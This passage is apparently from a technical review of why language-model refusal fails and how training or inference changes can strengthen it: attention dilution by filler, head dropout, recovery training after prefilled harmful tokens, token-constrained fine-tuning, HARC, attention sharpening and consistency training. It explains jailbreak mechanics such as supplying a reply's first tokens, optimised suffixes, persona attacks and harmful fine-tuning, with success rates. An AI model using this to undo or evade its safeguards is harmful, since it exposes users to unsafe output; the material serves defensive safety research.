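
Half the layers in gpt-oss let each token attend only to a window of 128 tokens. For tokens near a harmful passage, this limits how much filler can dilute attention in those layers, however long the text is. In the dilution example, a window with 20 harmful tokens and 108 filler tokens would still give the harmful ones 26% of the attention. The other layers must carry the harmful signal to the end of the text and can still dilute it, but the signal may be stronger to begin with.

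The model also comes from a family trained to reason before answering. A guard model that writes out its reasoning could mention the suspicious passage there, putting the evidence close to the final label. OpenAI also extended gpt-oss to handle about 131,000 tokens, so the longest texts in the study may have been less unusual for it than for other guard models.

The arithmetic gives no reason to credit the learned term either, so this model's stability is not evidence that learned sink terms protect against dilution.

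Varying gpt-oss's reasoning effort, which users can set to low, medium or high, would help test one of the alternatives. If unsafe recall on long texts fell sharply at low effort, reasoning would probably explain much of the stability.

Testing the architecture itself requires two models that differ only in their attention. Qiu and colleagues have released models from their gating experiments, so an experimenter could give a gated model and its ordinary counterpart the same safety training, then add filler to harmful requests and count refusals. The experimenter should also measure what each head adds along the refusal direction on harmless prompts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* uses a similar projection to rank heads by their importance for safety. If gating works as the arithmetic implies, the gated model's idle heads should add less along that direction,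 especially in long prompts, while attention in its active heads should shift from the harmful words to the filler about as fast as in the ordinary model.

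## Training and inference changes that could make refusal more robust

Developers cannot easily replace the attention mechanism of a trained chat model, but they can train the model a little further or change how it runs. These changes address different weaknesses, so one that stops jailbreaks may not help with long filler text. A model can also look safer because it refuses more requests of every kind, so its replies to harmless requests matter as much as its refusals.

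### Safety concentrated in a few heads

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* ranks attention heads by their importance for refusal, scoring each by |o · r|, where o is the head's output at the last token and r is a unit-length refusal direction. Zeroing a moderate number of high-scoring heads made harmful replies much more common. The ranking is only a rough guide because the absolute value can also give high scores to heads that push against refusal.

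The proposed remedy is head-level dropout. Whenever the model trains on a harmful prompt, each head has a 50% chance of being switched off, and the remaining heads' outputs are doubled to keep the expected total the same. Suppose refusal needs a total push of 3. If one head supplies a push of 6, refusal fails half the time. If twelve heads supply 0.5 each, or 1 each after doubling, refusal fails only when fewer than three stay on, about 2% of the time. Training therefore favours spreading refusal across many heads.

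The researchers trained four models on 256 harmful instructions, using the models' own replies as targets. They also included harmless instructions, without dropout, to preserve ordinary behaviour. The table shows harmful replies under two kinds of attack and refusals of harmless requests that models tend to reject by mistake.

| Model | Genetic-search attack, before and after | Adaptive attack, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
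|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71.0% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.0% | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% → 1.3% | 100% → 0.0% | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% → 2.0% | 100% → 2.0% | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% → 21.0% | 100% → 4.0% | 14.5% → 13.3% |

The largest drop on any of seven ability benchmarks was 2.5 points. Removing high-scoring heads also did much less damage after this training than before. But the main comparison is with the original models, not with models trained on the same prompts without dropout, so the extra refusal training may account for some of the gain.

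It is also unclear whether the refusal computation spread across more heads. The MLPs could instead have learned to respond more strongly to the remaining heads' output. This is plausible because Zong and colleagues found that trained MLP weights transfer far more refusal than trained attention weights.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea more directly by ablating a model's existing refusal mechanisms during training, so that the model has to learn new ones.

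### Safety concentrated in the first words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The probability of a harmful reply is

P(reply) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token).

Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful reply's first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.8. The model will then very rarely produce the harmful reply on its own, but anyone who can supply the first token will get the rest 80% of the time.

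One remedy is to train the model on replies that begin to answer a harmful request and then refuse. Each training example contained a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Half the time k was zero, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. In Llama 2 7B, this training reduced the rate of harmful replies from 57.0% to 4.5% when an attacker supplied the first 40 tokens. Attacks that add an optimised suffix to the request still succeeded 19.0% of the time on AdvBench, down from 65.6%. Performance on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from a 51.8% win rate against a reference model to 49.5%.

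Later tests showed that this protection fades. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues compared recovery training in Gemma 2 9B with their own method, which inserts template tokens into a reply. Then either the model continues or a probe checks for harm.

| Method | Stopped or refused after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 14.0% |
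| Recovery training | 58.1% | 12.8% |
| Inserted tokens, model continues | 90.8% | 6.2% |
| Inserted tokens, probe | 100.0% | 0.4% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column count only what the added check flags; the model's own refusals are additional. Recovery training was also fragile. After 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the refusal rate following 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%, but the probe still caught more than 99% after 1,000 steps.

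The probe takes about 25 milliseconds per check, compared with nearly 500 for a guard model reading a 10,000-token reply. It needs access to the model's internal activations, and some harmful text may appear before a check stops the reply. Like Leong and colleagues' monitoring of the reply, it does not change the model's first decision.

Training can still affect tokens further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a staged version. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly on average between reply positions 20 and 100, and was also more resistant to attacks that supply the start of a reply.

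### Fine-tuning that overwrites refusal words

The first tokens are also where harmful fine-tuning acts fastest. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. They therefore changed the training loss to limit how far the early tokens could move. Compared with ordinary training, the new loss multiplies the update from token t by

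wₜ = 2σ(βₜΔₜ), where Δₜ = log p_original(yₜ) − log p_tuned(yₜ).

Here yₜ is the token in the training example, and βₜ sets the strength of the limit. Suppose fine-tuning has already made a token 7.4 times as likely as it was in the original model, so Δₜ = −2. For tokens 2 to 5, where βₜ = 2, the weight is only 0.04 and learning nearly stops. For later tokens, where βₜ = 0.1, the weight is 0.90.

This constraint kept harmful replies at 4.6% after training on the 100 harmful examples, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Performance on most harmless tasks dropped little, but Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K after fine-tuning was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it.

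Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, constrain particular tokens instead of positions. They ran a chat model and its base model on the chat model's safe replies to harmful prompts and compared the probabilities the two models assigned to each token. The 50 tokens whose probability differed most included "I", "cannot", "provide" and the comma. Raising the scores of these tokens by 5 in the base model Qwen2.5 7B cut harmful replies from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens had little effect. This test used only harmful prompts, and such a large boost would presumably make the model refuse many harmless ones too.

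During fine-tuning, their method adds a penalty when the model's probabilities for these 50 tokens drift from those of the original chat model. It leaves the other tokens largely free to change. The table shows results after training on 4,500 mathematics examples and 500 harmful ones. Each cell gives GSM8K accuracy, followed by harmful replies on HarmBench.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
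|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7%, 94.5% | 75.6%, 87.0% | 75.7%, 86.0% |
| Early-token constraint | 56.0%, 80.0% | 77.6%, 78.5% | 78.6%, 42.5% |
| Safety-token constraint | 80.9%, 29.5% | 75.8%, 0.0% | 79.8%, 14.5% |

The improvement came mainly from changing the reference that the model had to match, rather than from the choice of tokens. In a test on news classification, constraining every token left harmful replies at 73.0%, and constraining only the 50 safety tokens reduced this to 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%, and changing the reference lowered it to 10.5%.

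The original reference was the chat model's predictions on a harmful training example, but a harmful answer can make even that model less likely to refuse. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed in the model's predictions when given only the reply, without the request. Near the start of the reply, their formula always gives this second set of predictions between about 27% and 73% of the weight, so it affects harmless examples too.

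They did not report how often the trained models refused harmless requests. Fixed refusal wording may cause such refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that standard refusal statements in safety data encourage surface-level associations with words in the request. A constraint that preserves refusal words might preserve these associations too. Surgery does not single out any words, though its training examples include refusals.

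### Harm that the model recognises but does not refuse

Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal intact, or the reverse. HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues developed, trains a model so that harmful requests activate both. It measures the harmfulness direction at the last request token and the refusal direction at a template token after it. If p and q are the cosines of the model's vectors with these two directions, the loss on a harmful prompt is

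max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q),

where m is the required minimum. With m = 0.5, a persona jailbreak that gives p = 0.6 and q = −0.1 has a loss of 0.6, all of it from the missing refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive value of p or q.

A second pair of terms does the same for the average vector over the first 32 tokens of the reply, which can catch harm that the model missed in the prompt. The method applies these losses at the two to four layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions are most distinct. It recalculates the directions every 200 steps because training gradually moves them.

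The two parts of the loss are separate, so nothing in it directly makes refusal depend on recognising harm. The directions still became more alike. In Llama 3.1 8B, their similarity rose sharply in the trained layers and stayed higher in the layers above.

The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with RepBend, an earlier method that changes internal representations more broadly. Each cell gives the value for Llama 3.1 8B, then Qwen2.5 7B.

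| Method | Successful attacks, average of four kinds | Successful attacks disguised as code | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0%, 63.2% | 35.0%, 41.7% | 10.9%, 9.1% | 66.8, 71.4 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7%, 25.7% | 45.5%, 50.5% | 23.9%, 33.9% | 64.7, 63.0 |
| RepBend | 7.8%, 1.9% | 29.5%, 2.5% | 87.8%, 100% | 55.1, 46.2 |
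| HARC | 9.2%, 13.3% | 29.0%, 34.0% | 3.5%, 2.6% | 67.0, 71.7 |

RepBend looks safest in Qwen only because the model refuses everything, whereas HARC reduces both successful attacks and false refusals. Coupling may not explain all of this improvement, since HARC also penalises changes to the model's replies to harmless prompts and the ordinary refusal training did not. Chua and colleagues did not vary the strength of that penalty. They found that coupling at both the prompt and the reply gave the fewest false refusals, though coupling at only one of them stopped about as many attacks.

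HARC helps least with requests disguised as code, because it can only strengthen an existing signal and these requests hardly activate either direction. Combining it with preference training cut the attack success rate to 1.5% in Llama but raised it to 26.0% in Qwen.

The method is easy to add to a model because Chua and colleagues released it as a set of small added matrices with about 1% as many parameters as the model. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid it, perhaps because it changes so little of the network. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the method.

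A model's harmfulness signal may be more durable than the link between that signal and refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the signal, so a detector that reads it directly might still work after it no longer triggers refusal.

*LLM-VA*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, makes a similar connection by calculating the weight changes directly. These changes align the direction for answering a request with the direction for judging it harmless.

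### Attention that drifts from the request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how jailbreaks change how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to a harmful request. In Gemma 2 9B, adding a 60-token suffix that the attacker had not yet optimised reduced the median head's attention to the request to about 80% of its original level. Optimising the suffix reduced it to about 30%. Dilution by the added tokens might account for much of the first drop, but the second depends on the suffix's content, since its length stayed the same.

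Their defence, attention sharpening, divides attention scores by a temperature T below 1 while the model writes its reply:

αᵢ′ = A × exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T).

The sum is over the prompt tokens, and A is the head's original total attention to them. This total therefore stays the same, but the head concentrates it on the highest-scoring tokens.

In the dilution example, the effect of rescaling depends on whether the sink is among the rescaled tokens. The paper defines the input as including the chat template, which would normally contain the sink, but it also describes the method as rescaling attention to the user's prompt. The table shows both cases with 30,000 filler tokens and the same scores as before: 4 for each harmful token, 8 for the sink and 0 for filler.

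| Temperature | Harmful share, sink included | Harmful share, sink left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 0.2 | below 0.001% | 91% |

Including the sink in the sharpening has the same drawback as in guard models. Leaving it out lets the head recover most of its attention to the harmful words, so a developer would do better to do that or to sharpen only selected heads. Sharpening would still backfire in any head that scores the attack text above the request.

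Hu and colleagues tested sharpening on jailbreak prompts that had all worked against the unprotected models. With sharpening, 28% still worked on Gemma 2 9B, 47% on Llama 3.1 8B, 53% on Qwen2.5 7B and 75% on Mistral 7B. The average win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 83.2% to 80.7%. Lower temperatures blocked more attacks but made ordinary replies worse.

Sharpening may have blocked these attacks without restoring refusal. Hu and colleagues note that it may concentrate attention on the attack text, so the model misses the harmful request and writes something irrelevant. That counts as a blocked attack, but the same confusion would be a fault on a harmless request. The tests also used jailbreak text, so we can't tell from them how well sharpening works against neutral filler.

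### Filler that should make no difference

Correctly masking padding added by software prevents it from diluting the request, acting as a sink or adding anything to a head's output. Himelstein and colleagues warn that developers can cause errors by leaving out the mask, using the end-of-sequence token as padding or putting padding on the wrong side of the prompt. A simple check is to run the same prompts with and without padding and confirm that the outputs match, apart from small rounding differences.

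Masking cannot help with filler that a user writes, because the software cannot identify which text is irrelevant. Himelstein and colleagues suggest training models to ignore padding, then testing whether they also learn to ignore other irrelevant input. No published study appears to have tested this approach on refusal with neutral filler.

The closest work uses jailbreak text instead. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt containing misleading additions as they would to the clean version. In the output-based method, the model answers the clean prompt and is then trained to give the same answer to the altered one, so nobody has to write a new refusal.

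The other method matches activations. It minimises the average of

‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that the two prompts share, where h₀ comes from the model before this training. If the added text comes before the request, these tokens include the request and the template tokens after it. If the added text comes after the request, only the closing template tokens match. Either way, the method acts on positions where earlier studies found the refusal decision.

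Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to misleading additions, and the output-based method worked better against jailbreaks. Matching the final answer may be easier than reproducing the same activations because it doesn't constrain how the model ignores the added text. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also trains models to refuse a reworded harmful request as they would the direct one.

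An experimenter could adapt the output-based method by adding filler, either neutral prose, code or repeated tokens, to both harmful and harmless training requests. If only the harmful requests had filler, the model might learn to refuse any prompt that contains it. The experimenter should then test the model with kinds and lengths of filler that were absent from training, and compare it with a model trained on the same requests and answers without filler.

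Such training might teach heads to score harmful words further above the filler, which would reduce dilution. It might also teach the MLPs to refuse on weaker evidence, which would leave the dilution in place and could increase false refusals. Recording attention and the refusal projection alongside the replies would help distinguish these two effects.

Complete invariance might also remove the gains in mathematical reasoning that Shi and colleagues obtained with meaningless tokens. Whether text is filler depends on the request. An article about chemistry is irrelevant to a question about football but essential if the user asks for a summary of it. Training would therefore have to vary the request as well as the added text, so that the model learns to judge relevance instead of ignoring long passages.
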